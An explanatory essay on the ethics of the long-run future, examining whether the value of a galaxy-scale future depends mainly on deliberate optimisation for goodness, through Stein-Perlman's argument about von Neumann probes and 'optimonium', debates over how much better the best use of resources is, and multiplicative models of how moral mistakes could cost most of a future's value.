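# Does the value of a galaxy-scale future depend mainly on whether anyone deliberately optimises it for goodness?

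## What does the claim say, and what does it assume?

The ethics of the long-run future is a branch of moral philosophy that asks how present choices affect whoever may live thousands or billions of years from now. Much of it concerns space, because nearly all the matter and energy that Earth's descendants could ever use lies outside the solar system. If they spread to other stars, they could live on this matter, compute with it, build monuments from it, or leave it alone. Writers in the field disagree about how much that choice matters. Some expect any free and prosperous civilisation to be about as good as a civilisation can get. Others think one use of those resources is so much better than the ordinary ones that a prosperous civilisation which never looked for it would waste almost everything it had.

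Zach Stein-Perlman put the case for the more demanding view in a few lines on the EA Forum, an online discussion board of the effective altruism movement, on 4 March 2025. Toby Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, had that day invited forum members to an Existential Choices Debate Week, to run from 17 to 23 March. The question was whether extra effort does more good by preventing extinction or by improving the futures in which Earth's descendants survive. Stein-Perlman's comment underneath goes like this, in paraphrase:

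1. In expectation, almost all the resources our successors affect will come to them by way of von Neumann probes, self-replicating spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at each destination.
2. So, for anyone who thinks the amount of good in the world matters, the thing to ask about a possible future is whether its inhabitants launch the probes, and what the probes then build.
3. The best thing they could build, which he calls "optimonium", is wildly better than anything people would get without really optimising for goodness. The question therefore narrows to whether the probes build roughly the best possible thing, roughly the worst, or something else.

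He considers all three very likely, though he calls the third "controversial". He adds that even if readers reject the third step, considerations about just our solar system or just this century miss the point.

Stein-Perlman qualifies the claim in two ways. He allows that our successors might affect a great deal without sending anything anywhere, through "acausal trade" (cooperation between agents who can never communicate but can reason about each other's choices) or, if our world is a simulation, by influencing whoever runs it. In a follow-up, he also conceded that the probability of optimonium is only an approximation. The better quantity is the expected fraction of resources that will go to it, which makes the question one of degree rather than all-or-nothing.

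### Optimonium and its ancestors

Optimonium is a placeholder name for whichever arrangement of matter and energy yields the most value per unit of resources. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, call it "valorium". They use the name Extremity of the Best for the thesis that the most efficient use of resources is far more valuable than almost all other likely uses, and they remain agnostic about it. Nobody knows what optimonium would look like. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that it might be as large as a planet with a history spanning epochs, or as small as a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

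Stein-Perlman imagines the probes filling the universe with copies of the same thing. This assumes that the value each parcel of resources adds doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere. Someone who values variety for its own sake would need the repeated unit to be much larger, perhaps an entire galaxy with no two worlds alike.

His only support for the third step is a footnote quoting Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, a blog post about a narrower question. Shulman was writing for hedonistic utilitarians, who want to maximise pleasure minus pain. He observed that life on Earth produces both at a very low density compared with what advanced computers might do, since living things use a tiny part of the Sun's output and nervous systems use less still. He then coined two words. "Hedonium" is computing matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit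 of energy, and "dolorium" is the same for pain. If a civilisation that had settled the galaxy spent a nontrivial part of its resources on either, a hedonist could ignore nearly everything else and estimate the total as

(expected hedonium × H) − (expected dolorium × D),

where H and D stand for the pleasure and the pain that a joule buys at maximum efficiency. Human and animal life would be a rounding error, and so, Shulman thought, would computers doing other work.

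Shulman's default guess was that H equals D, though Knutsson (2017) disputes this symmetry in a published reply. If they are equal, the sum is positive as long as people make moderately more hedonium than dolorium, and Shulman thought quite weak benevolence could be enough for that. But he was asking whether the total would be above zero, while Stein-Perlman asks how close it would come to the maximum, which is a much harder standard to meet. The footnote also doesn't fully support the third step, because Shulman's reasoning covers only pleasure and pain, while Stein-Perlman extends the conclusion to whatever turns out to be good.

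Shulman was building on Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which treated the energy of every unused star as lost value and estimated that computers in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, could support about 10^38 human lives per century. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care above all about making sure settlement eventually happens. This conclusion needed only the modest assumption that the lives would be worth living, and did not depend on how much better than that they could be.

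### How much there is to use

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything within it the affectable universe. This region contains less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can now observe, but that is still about 20 billion galaxies, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill, and roughly 10^22 star systems, according to MacAskill and Assadi.

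These numbers depend on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that someone would have to redo the analysis if that model turned out to be substantially wrong. The horizon exists only if the expansion accelerates, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). If it doesn't accelerate, probes could in principle go further, so an error about acceleration would not weaken the argument.

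Self-replication makes such numbers conceivable. Each time every probe builds a copy of itself, the fleet doubles, and 73 doublings turn one probe into about 10^22, one for each star system within reach. Manufacturing would then no longer be an obstacle, though travel would still take billions of years. A civilisation that stayed at home would have one star, and even one that filled the Milky Way would have only one galaxy out of 20 billion.

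Scale by itself gets Stein-Perlman only as far as his second step. To see what the third adds, suppose that value is proportional to resources, that a unit of resources in its best use is worth 1, and that a unit in ordinary use is worth *e*. If people put a fraction *f* of everything to the best use and the rest to ordinary uses, the average value per unit is

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *e*.

If *e* is one half, a future in which nobody aims at the best (*f* = 0) still achieves half of the possible value, and deliberate optimisation could at most double it. If *e* is one in a thousand, the same future achieves only 0.1% of the possible value, and devoting just 1% of resources to the best use would make the total about eleven times larger. The number of galaxies is the same in both cases, and only the gap between the best use and an ordinary one differs, so the argument is much weaker if that gap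 is small.

### A scale for comparing futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define what it means for one future to be "half as good" as another. They give extinction, meaning that humanity dies out and no morally valuable successor replaces it, a value of 0, and the best feasible future a value of 1. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so it is a very lucky outcome but still short of the best that physics allows. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction, and 0.1 if those chances are 10% and 90%. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. A future is worth −1 if a gamble with an even chance of that future or the best feasible one is exactly as good as extinction.

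The literature often uses two thresholds. A mostly-great future is worth at least 0.5, and a near-best future, or "eutopia", at least 0.9. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the lower threshold has no special significance, since going from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth just as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55. The scale presupposes that any two futures can be ranked against each other, which some moral philosophers deny, so they cannot use it. But one can use it without being a utilitarian or thinking that people must always bring about the best outcome.

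The definition is more demanding than it looks, which Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate with the example of a common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they choose, and all of them are very happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose from many cultures and communities. Science advances without endangering anyone. Bargaining has replaced war, the natural world has recovered, and there is hardly any suffering among animals or artificial beings.

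Anyone who denies that common-sense utopia is a mostly-great future has to say that a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having common-sense utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitively obvious, but they favour views that imply it. People who hold a linear view, on which twice the resources, equally well used, can yield twice the value, must go much further. If the best feasible future makes good use of most of the reachable stars, a utopia around one of them has at most about one part in 10^22 of that future's value, and they should give it up for a one-in-a-billion chance of the best feasible future. Many readers will reasonably take that as a reason to reject the linear view, and anyone who defends the argument should answer them.

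If common-sense utopia falls short, it is mainly because it is small. Building a copy around every star would fix that and create a lovely galaxy-scale future. But that future might still have a low value if some other use of the same stars would produce thousands of times more. Stein-Perlman's third step is about this shortfall in value-efficiency, the amount of value produced per unit of resources.

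### What "left to chance" can mean

Optimising for goodness means choosing how to use resources because the result is best, and being ready to change course after learning that something else is better. Philosophers call this pursuing the good *de dicto*, which means wanting whatever turns out to be good rather than a particular thing one believes to be good. An unoptimised future is one in which nobody with much power does this. It can come about in several ways, which people who worry about "leaving the future to chance" often fail to distinguish.

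Competition can determine what the future contains without anyone choosing it. If the probes that copy themselves fastest take the most territory, fast copiers eventually fill space. A reader calling himself Hedonic Treader raised this under Shulman's post. He argued that Darwinian selection favours whatever reproduces, so an uncoordinated expansion would probably contain little hedonium and little dolorium, and the difference between them might not dominate the value of a big future.

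Self-interest is different because somebody is in charge but wants other things. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an immortal dictator who finds out what is morally valuable and does not care, or who avoids finding out in case it changes his mind. Self-interest can also produce optimonium by accident. Shulman mentions people who might turn themselves into hedonium for their own enjoyment, and this would be optimonium if hedonists are right about value.

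Other people sincerely pursue a mistaken ideal. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a civilisation that spends its wealth on endless temples to its favoured god. Its members may plan as carefully, and give up as much, as anyone who aims at the good. They count as optimising for goodness if they would stop on learning of something better, and as optimising for temples if they would carry on regardless. The temples could look the same in both cases, even forever, because people who would stop might never learn of anything better.

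With drift, the galaxies would stay empty without anyone deciding that they should, because the question would never come up. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that making a society bigger need not make its existing members better off, so a future could stay tiny without anyone noticing a loss.

It matters which of these dangers one fears, because fixing one may not fix the others. A world government strong enough to restrain competition would end selection among the probes, but it would not protect against an indifferent dictator, who might well control that government.

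### The premises

Stein-Perlman's three steps concern what the probes build. The claim that a future's value depends mainly on whether anyone deliberately optimises it is stronger, because it also concerns why they build it. Written out in full, it rests on these premises:

1. Almost all the resources that Earth's descendants will ever affect lie beyond the solar system, and probes can reach them.
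2. The best use of those resources is far better than almost any other likely use.
3. Near misses are costly. A civilisation that gets most things right and one important thing wrong can still lose most of the available value.
4. Value keeps growing with resources, at least roughly in proportion, even across billions of galaxies.
5. Competition for space leaves the winners enough slack to decide what to do with it.
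6. People will not reach the best use through self-interest, habit or luck. Someone has to aim at it, and whether anyone powerful will is a real uncertainty.
7. If only a minority aim at the good, they cannot get most of what they want anyway by bargaining with everyone else.
8. What the rest of the future contains is worth roughly nothing, as opposed to a great deal less than nothing.
9. For the claim to guide action as well as opinion, people alive today must be able to change the odds.

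## How much better is the best use of resources than an ordinary one?

Stein-Perlman's only support for a large gap between the best use of a star and an ordinary use was Shulman's calculation in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, which assumes the gap. Shulman counts only hedonium, which produces H units of pleasure per joule, and dolorium, which produces D units of pain per joule, and treats everything else as negligible.

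Whether ordinary minds are negligible depends on how much less pleasure they yield per joule than hedonium. Shulman assumes the gap is large but doesn't give a figure. Suppose a civilisation turns 2% of its resources into hedonium and 1% into dolorium, with H and D both set at 1. The net is 0.01. If the other 97% runs ordinary minds that yield a thousandth as much pleasure per joule as hedonium, they add about 0.001, so leaving them out changes little. If they yield a tenth as much, they add 0.097, nearly ten times the net that Shulman counts.

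Shulman gave reasons for expecting ordinary uses to come out so low. Life on Earth leaves sunlight unused, better computers could run a nervous system on much less energy than an animal needs, and a programmer could strip the software down to whatever matters for pleasure and maximise that. But any civilisation that wants a lot of computing will capture starlight and build efficient computers, whatever it cares about. Only the stripped-down software requires someone to care about pleasure in particular. Comparing hedonium with a cow in a field therefore exaggerates what deliberate optimisation adds. The fair comparison is between hedonium and the same hardware running whatever its owners like. Shulman says only that the latter "would seem" orders of magnitude less important.

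He argued harder for his guess that H equals D, on the grounds that a feeling its owner can reflect on, remember and act upon needs the same machinery whether it is pleasant or painful. Animals may well feel pain more intensely than pleasure, but their feelings evolved to steer behaviour, whereas the pleasure in hedonium is at its maximum. Gwern, a reader, objected under the post that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasant minds may be harder to make and maintain. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to bodily damage, and that artificial minds needn't copy the link. Knutsson points out that equal output per joule leaves out the resources needed to produce the hardware and its software, and pain could need fewer. Across a galaxy, a difference in the resources used once for design would hardly matter, but a difference in those used for manufacturing would. This dispute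 affects whether the hedonist's total is positive, but not how far ordinary uses fall below the best one, which depends on H alone.

### A precise version

MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk*, turn the loose thesis of Extremity of the Best into one that could be true or false. They assume no extinction in the near term and consider how much value each use of resources in the future will yield per unit. They then define three probability distributions:

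- D covers the value-efficiency of future uses, as present evidence best supports it. (It has nothing to do with Shulman's D.)
- D* is the same distribution with two things removed: every use whose value is zero or negative, and every use at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile of D.
- D° keeps only the uses at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in D.

Extremity of the Best holds if uses that do some good without being among the best (D*) are worth, on average, less than a thousandth as much as near-best uses (D°).

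That condition is hard to meet, because a few fairly good uses can raise the average. If 1% of the uses in D* are a fifth as good as the best, the average is at least 0.002 of the best and the thesis is false, even if the other 99% produce almost no value.

Extremity of the Best, as MacAskill and Assadi define it, leaves out worthless uses, so it can be false even when nearly all the resources outside the best use are wasted. Suppose the evidence suggests that 2% of resources will go to the best use, 1% to something a tenth as good, and 97% to things with no value. D° then averages 1 and D* averages 0.1, so the thesis fails by a factor of a hundred. Yet the 98% of resources outside the best use yield, on average, only about a thousandth of what they could have. Someone could therefore reject the thesis and still think that an unoptimised future would waste 99.9% of what it had. Stein-Perlman's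 argument depends only on the wider average, which includes the worthless uses, so doubts about the precise thesis weaken his argument less than they seem to.

### Possible uses and likely uses

MacAskill and Assadi reject a quick argument for the thesis. The argument starts from the fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter and energy are worthless dust, gas or noise, so the best arrangement is vastly better than almost all possible ones. It concludes that the best is also vastly better than almost all likely ones. They compare this to reasoning that General Motors is very unlikely to produce a working car because almost no arrangement of matter is one. But people don't pick arrangements at random. The uses a civilisation might really choose are a minute fraction of the possible ones, and they could all be rather good.

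But General Motors produces working cars because it is trying to. A firm whose staff built whatever they enjoyed building would produce few working cars, however competent they were. So the example shows that an outcome can be likely even if it is a tiny share of what is possible, but it gives no reason to expect good results from people who are aiming at something else. How good those results are depends on how closely what people want resembles what is valuable. For instance, people generally want to be happy, and on a hedonistic view that already makes their choices far better than random ones.

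Moorhouse and MacAskill come close to making the same mistake. They say their claim is about likely uses of resources, but they argue for it partly on the grounds that future beings could do an astronomical number of things with resources, and they conclude that the vast majority of ways of using resources fall far short of the best. The number of possible uses is little evidence about the likely ones unless we also know how people will search among them.

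### Fat tails

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme values are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that wealth, city sizes, the popularity of creative works and citations of scientific papers all have fat tails. The good done per dollar by different health programmes in poor countries seems to have one too. They think value-efficiency in the far future will probably also be fat-tailed.

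I wouldn't put much weight on city sizes and citation counts, because people move to big cities and cite famous papers, so success there attracts more success. No similar process makes one joule of computing produce more pleasure than another. Comparisons of health programmes are a closer parallel because they measure good done per unit of cost. But the differences between programmes largely reflect how cheaply each can remove an existing harm, so we can learn little from them about how good the best state of affairs could be.

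Moorhouse and MacAskill also need much less than a thousandfold gap. They want to show that few futures are mostly great. On a linear view, this requires only that most resources go to uses less than half as good as the best, so a gap of three to one would be enough. MacAskill can therefore find fat tails likely in one paper and decline to endorse Extremity of the Best in the other.

A heavy tail alone wouldn't establish the stronger thesis. Suppose the value of different uses follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its natural logarithm follows a bell curve. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, a use at the 99.9th percentile is about 22 times as good as the median use. If the standard deviation is 2, it is about 480 times as good. Both distributions have heavy tails, and no one has data on the far future that would show which is more accurate.

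MacAskill and Assadi offer some constraints on the shape of the distribution. Value-efficiency can be negative, since people can use resources to produce suffering, so a plain lognormal curve can't describe the whole distribution, though it might describe the positive part. There is very likely a ceiling, because a given amount of energy supports only so much computation and, on many views, only so much experience. They expect a bump at the top from people who try to maximise the good, and a much smaller one at the bottom from people who try to maximise the bad. The ceiling rules out unlimited gaps, but it could be anywhere from three times to a million times higher than ordinary use.

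### What human experience suggests

For a hedonist, the most direct evidence is how widely human experiences already vary. MacAskill and Assadi cite two famous reports. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life. If "a few seconds" means five, each second of bliss would be worth about sixty million seconds of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who cite the same passages, suspect hyperbole and doubt that either man would have made the trade.

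The survey evidence is weaker than its repeated citation suggests. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) argue that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $1.75 each. Respondents described their most intense pleasures and pains, rated them on a slider from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times more intense the top experience was than the second. Of the 110 responses, 13 looked like bots or jokes, and further exclusions for ambiguous or inconsistent answers left 77 for pleasure and 77 for pain.

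The median answer was that the most intense experience was twice as intense as the second, for both pleasure and pain. The middle half of the answers ran from 1.5 to 3.5 for pleasure and from 1.5 to 5 for pain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy extrapolate from these answers to a hundredfold range of intensity. Six or seven doublings produce a range that wide, so if the top step is already a doubling, only a few more of that size would be needed. Even steps by a factor of 1.1 or 1.2 would produce it in about thirty. They also simulated people who remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences and found that a lognormal distribution of intensity matched the answers better than a normal one.

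The extrapolation needs care because in a heavy-tailed distribution the gap between first and second place tends to be larger than the gaps further down. Beating a single bell curve is also an easy test for the simulation. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge that people may misremember, exaggerate, or struggle to put feelings into ratings. Twelve respondents in the pain sample and thirteen in the pleasure sample rated their second most intense experience higher on the slider than their most intense one. The Qualia Research Institute, where Gómez-Emilsson works, approved the study's funding and ethics. The researchers call the study a pilot and ask for a larger one.

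Even if the hundredfold range is real, it is a range of intensity per moment, whereas the premise concerns value per unit of resources. If a bliss a thousand times as intense takes a thousand times as much computation, a civilisation gains nothing per joule by producing it. One objection that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy list against their own hypothesis is that processing sensations uses energy, so natural selection would favour feelings only just strong enough to prompt action. They reply that the brain may need spare range for rare occasions when many good or bad things coincide. But neither the objection nor the reply establishes how energy use rises with intensity, which a designer of hedonium would need to know.

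The Weber-Fechner laws, on the other hand, say that perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each tenfold increase in the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. MacAskill and Assadi cite some indication that pleasant feelings behave this way too, which would suggest light tails. But they add that the tails could still be heavy if the law holds within each kind of experience while the kinds themselves differ enormously in value. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but either could be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

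Another reason to discount the law here is that it relates feelings to inputs from outside the body, whereas someone building minds to feel pleasure could adjust the feeling directly.

### Two choices about ten years

MacAskill and Assadi also ask what people would give up for the best possible experience. In their straw polls, people generally refused a 50/50 gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of maximally good experiences. MacAskill and Assadi admit that a wish not to die could explain this, so they offer two choices meant to reduce that effect. In both, the safe option is ten years in which every moment is as good as the best experiences of your life so far.

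In one choice, the alternative is a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years that are, on balance, no better than being unconscious. Someone who maximises expected wellbeing should take the gamble only if the best possible experience is more than 1,000 times as good as the best they have known. In the other choice, the alternative is a guaranteed three days of the best possible experience, followed by the rest of the ten years at zero wellbeing. Ten years contain about 1,217 three-day periods, so the break-even ratio is a little over 1,200.

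MacAskill and Assadi think the guarantee is better in both cases, or at least not clearly worse. This suggests that people don't regard the best possible experience as a thousand times better than the best one in their own lives. The second choice is stronger evidence for this, because dislike of risk can't explain it. MacAskill and Assadi concede, however, that people might have trouble imagining an experience that no human has had.

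However, these choices compare the best possible experience with the best moments a person has had, which are already far better than their ordinary ones. If someone's best moments are 50 times as good as their ordinary ones, and the best possible experience is 100 times as good as their best moments, they should turn down both offers, even though the best possible experience is 5,000 times as good as an ordinary one. So the choices are evidence against a thousandfold gap only if ordinary use in the far future is close to the best of present human life. It might be, since everyone in a common-sense utopia is very happy, and people with advanced technology could presumably make their ordinary days very good. In that case, these choices measure the relevant gap, which looks smaller than a thousandfold.

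### What evolution left untried

People can only compare experiences that human brains produce, and natural selection shaped those brains for reproduction. MacAskill and Assadi use this to explain why it is so much easier to cause a person terrible pain than intense joy. An injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing within minutes, and no equally brief event can improve them as much. Strong pain was therefore more useful to our ancestors than equally strong pleasure. A mind with a different origin might feel joy at least as intense as the worst human pain.

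The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering, has questioned whether such joys exist. On one view of motivation, people act mainly to relieve needs and desires, and a fully contented person has nothing further to gain. Some Epicureans held that the absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If they were right, hedonium would just be a very large number of contented minds. The best use of resources could then beat an ordinary one by supporting more minds per joule or leaving fewer of them discontented, but not by making anyone ecstatic.

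Most people who have been very happy will find that hard to believe. The evolutionary argument does weaken any inference from human peaks to the peaks that are possible, but it doesn't establish how much higher those could be. It also improves the prospects for ordinary uses of resources, because people who know how to redesign their own capacity for joy have selfish reasons to do it. The gap between the best use and an ordinary one therefore grows only to the extent that people don't make the improvements available to them.

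### If pleasure is not the measure

All this evidence assumes hedonism. On a preference theory, what matters is whether beings get what they want, and the size of the gap then depends on how to compare the strength of wants across different minds. MacAskill and Assadi imagine creating a being that desires some wonderful life vastly more than it desires the best lives humans have today. One could say that this being gets enormously more satisfaction from the wonderful life than any human gets from a good one. Or one could say that it gets about as much as we do, and would get very little from a life like ours. The being's choices are the same under both descriptions, so watching it choose would not settle the question. An engineer who wanted to fill space with satisfied preferences would need an answer before knowing what to build. (Some writers call such a product "utilitronium", a term that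 EA Forum's *Hedonium* describes as sometimes meaning the same as hedonium and sometimes covering other bearers of value, such as satisfied preferences.)

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship or the appreciation of beauty, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. MacAskill and Assadi say they don't know how one would find out whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is a thousand times as good as an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset. It is hard to see what evidence could help; a survey, for example, would only show people's opinions.

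They are therefore agnostic about Extremity of the Best. The evidence for their thousandfold version is a pilot survey, two thought experiments and some analogies, so I think agnosticism may be the right verdict and that treating the premise as established goes too far.

### Does a small chance of a huge gap settle it?

Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that if you are merely unsure whether value-efficiency has a fat tail, your overall probability distribution has one, because the fat-tailed possibility supplies all the extreme values. A modest chance of a thousandfold gap might therefore support the argument nearly as well as certainty would.

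The answer depends on whether you hold the value of an ordinary use or the best use fixed across moral views. Suppose you give 90% credence to a view on which the best use is 10 times as good as an ordinary one, and 10% to a view on which it is 1,000 times as good. If both views assign an ordinary use a value of 1, the best use has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109. If both instead assign the best use a value of 1, an ordinary use has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.09, so with the same credences the best use is only about 11 times as good. Philosophers disagree about which comparison is right, and some doubt that such comparisons between moral views mean anything.

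MacAskill and Assadi add that the method which favours a large gap also favours ever larger ones. If you take seriously a view on which the best use is 1,000 times better, you should give some credence to one on which it is 100,000 times better, and it would be strange to think the second view a hundred times less likely. The second view then dominates the calculation, until one with a factor of ten billion does, and so on. The expected value of the best use ends up larger than any finite number. That seems a good reason to distrust the method, and so to leave the size of the gap open.

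### How large a gap the argument needs

Since nobody knows the size of the gap, it helps to see how the conclusion changes with it. The earlier formula will do, with *f* still the share of resources in the best use and *r* now standing for the average value-efficiency of the rest:

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*.

The optimised part supplies more than half of the total when *f* is greater than (1 − *f*) × *r*, which rearranges to *f* > *r*/(1 + *r*).

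| Average value-efficiency of the rest (*r*) | Share needed to supply half the value | Total if *f* = 0 | Total if *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 0.1 | about 9% | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | about 33% | 0.5 | 0.55 |

If the best use of resources is a thousand times as good as an ordinary one, people who care about the good and control 10% of the resources make the future about a hundred times as good as it would be without them. If the best use is ten times as good, they nearly double the future's value, and if it is twice as good, they increase it by a tenth. So the argument can still be important if the factor is below a thousand, but the word "mainly" in its conclusion becomes hard to defend as *r* approaches one half.

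However, a small *r* makes the future's value depend mainly on optimisation only if *f* also varies between likely futures. Suppose *r* varies between 0.0001 and 0.001. If *f* is 5% in every likely future, because about the same proportion of people always turn out to care, optimisation supplies at least 98% of the value in each future but explains none of the difference between them. If *f* is always zero, the best future is ten times as good as the worst, entirely because of what people do when they are not aiming at the good. If *f* varies from, say, 0 to 5%, the best future is about 500 times as good as the worst, and most of that difference comes from optimisation.

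When *f* and *r* are both small, the total is close to *f* + *r*, so whichever varies more across the likely futures has more effect on the total. How much *f* varies depends partly on how many people hold power. If thousands of independent groups divide the stars, the proportion that aims at the good may be similar however history goes, whereas a single ruler could set it anywhere from nothing to nearly everything.

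## Can one mistake cost a future most of its value?

Several things might all have to go right for a future to come close to the best possible one, so an unoptimised future could fall far short even if no use of a star were a thousand times better than another. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this argument separately from their claims about fat tails.

They first note that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid rank. These arrangements came from moral beliefs rather than scarcity, and often even the victims did not recognise them as wrong. Today, people with very different moral views think the world is in the middle of a catastrophe, but they disagree about which one. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, more than a hundred times the number of homicides.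 Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases.

History is better evidence that large moral errors arise than that they last. Abolitionists ended legal slavery, and women won the vote in most countries. An error could destroy most of the value of billions of years only if something also stopped people from correcting it.

### Three possible mistakes

Suppose a society as free and rich as common-sense utopia also runs vast numbers of digital minds, meaning beings with moral status that exist as software. If people own these minds and may do what they like with them, the minds might suffer. Even if they don't, the loss could be enormous if their lives are much worse than they could have been. Owning them might also be wrong in itself, and switching one off might count as a death. Moorhouse and MacAskill also see a danger in giving every digital mind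 a vote. If their numbers grow faster than ours, they will soon control how society works, and if there is something distinctively important about human values, almost everything worthwhile could disappear. People could make these mistakes because they have false moral beliefs or don't care. They could also persuade themselves, because it is convenient, that software has no moral claims, perhaps with the help of AI advisers trained with the same bias.

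A second mistake concerns wellbeing. Hedonists, preference theorists and believers in an objective list mostly agree about how to help people today, because money, education and health are good for people on all three theories. They would agree much less about what a civilisation that could design minds should create. It might build "happiness machines", which are blissful but have no meaningful autonomy or growth, and on an objective-list theory that could lose nearly all the value the future could have had. Or it might fill the galaxies with lives of striving, friendship and understanding when only conscious experience mattered. Either mistake might leave something of value, since most objective lists include pleasure and most rich lives contain some. How much value the second mistake would lose depends on how much better hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible)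 is than ordinary happiness, which is unknown.

The third mistake is to fill space with identical copies of the best life anyone can find. Moorhouse and MacAskill say this could lose almost all value if diversity matters. The opposite error seems to lose much less. If diversity doesn't matter and a civilisation uses a thousand different designs, each at least 90% as good as the best, it loses at most 10% of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that there is often no safe option. That seems right about digital minds, but diversity may be an exception if many designs come close to the best.

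They list many other possible errors. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the ideal future might contain a huge number of fairly modest lives. On a critical-level view, which counts only wellbeing above some threshold and subtracts any shortfall, the same population might have little or even negative value. A rule that gives star systems to whoever arrives first could leave very few people owning them, while dividing them equally could give shares to people who squander them. Society might ban the most valuable goods, as most countries ban most recreational drugs. Or the first generation able to lock in its values permanently might do so without examining them.

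### Why nobody might complain

These errors could all occur without making anyone unhappy. A digital mind designed to enjoy serving its owner won't protest, a happiness machine can't miss friendship, and people who were never created can't object. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that future people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that they are highly satisfied with circumstances that are mediocre compared with what was possible.

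They also suspect that we misjudge how far we are from a mostly-great future. People often think that life would be nearly perfect if they had one more thing, then get it and notice what else is missing. If we judge societies in the same way, a mostly-great future will always seem close, however far off it is. People who keep wanting more at least have a sign that something is missing, and engineered contentment would remove it.

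Someone who thinks a good life is just a contented one will say there is no loss to notice. That's a fair reply about happiness machines. It works less well for digital minds if the contented people are their owners, because the minds themselves may not be contented.

### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future is a product of several factors, so one flaw could remove most of it. Total utilitarians already accept something like this, since on their view an immense population of the wrong kind of being has almost no value. Other people might multiply happiness, autonomy and diversity. A galaxy of happy, free clones would then fall far short because it lacks diversity, as would a galaxy of diverse, happy drones because it lacks autonomy.

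Their toy model gives each future a score between 0 and 1 on each of several factors. With five independent factors and every score equally likely, the average score on each factor is 1/2, so the average product is (1/2)^5, or 1/32, which is about 0.031. The share of futures whose product exceeds some value *v* is

1 − *v* × (1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + *L*³/6 + *L*⁴/24), where *L* = −ln *v*.

Three-quarters of futures score below about 0.034 in this model. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, as the best feasible future here, and only about 1.6% of futures reach half of that. Elsewhere they define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, which would be about 0.64 in this model, and only about 0.6% of futures would reach half of that.

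However, the model is a poor illustration of a single ruinous flaw, because most of the shortfall comes from mediocre scores on several factors. Even among futures that score at least 0.1 on every factor, the average product is only 0.55^5, or about 0.05, since these futures average 0.55 on each of the five factors.

The results also depend heavily on the spread of scores. If a civilisation always scored between 0.8 and 1 on each factor, the average product would be 0.59. There's also no obvious way to count factors. The treatment of digital minds could be one factor or three (ownership, death and political rights), and each new factor with the original spread halves the average. So 1/32 is an illustration rather than an estimate.

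The larger question is whether to multiply the scores at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the model to personal wellbeing, where someone whose life is going well except for severe depression may be closer to the median life than to the best. Multiplying plausibly fits depression, because depression spoils the enjoyment of everything else. But good friends can partly make up for a dull job, which is more like adding. If value were the average of the five scores instead of their product, most futures would be mostly great.

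### Are the factors independent?

A society with open debate and a habit of admitting mistakes will probably do better on digital minds, wellbeing and diversity, and an indifferent dictator may do badly on all three. In the extreme case, a future gets the same score *x* on every factor, so its value is *x*^5. It needs a score of about 0.87 to reach half the value of the best feasible future, and about 13% of futures score that high.

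| How the five scores combine | Average value | Share reaching half the 99.9th percentile | Share reaching half the 99.99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, perfectly correlated | 0.17 | 13% | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 69% | 62% |

Real factors presumably fall somewhere between the first two rows. Even with perfect correlation, 87% of futures fall short of mostly great, so correlation weakens the claim that mostly great futures are rare much less than switching from multiplying to averaging does. But perfect correlation rules out near misses, in which a civilisation gets four things right and the fifth badly wrong. It would also be a reason to work on whatever causes good judgement in general before working on each question separately.

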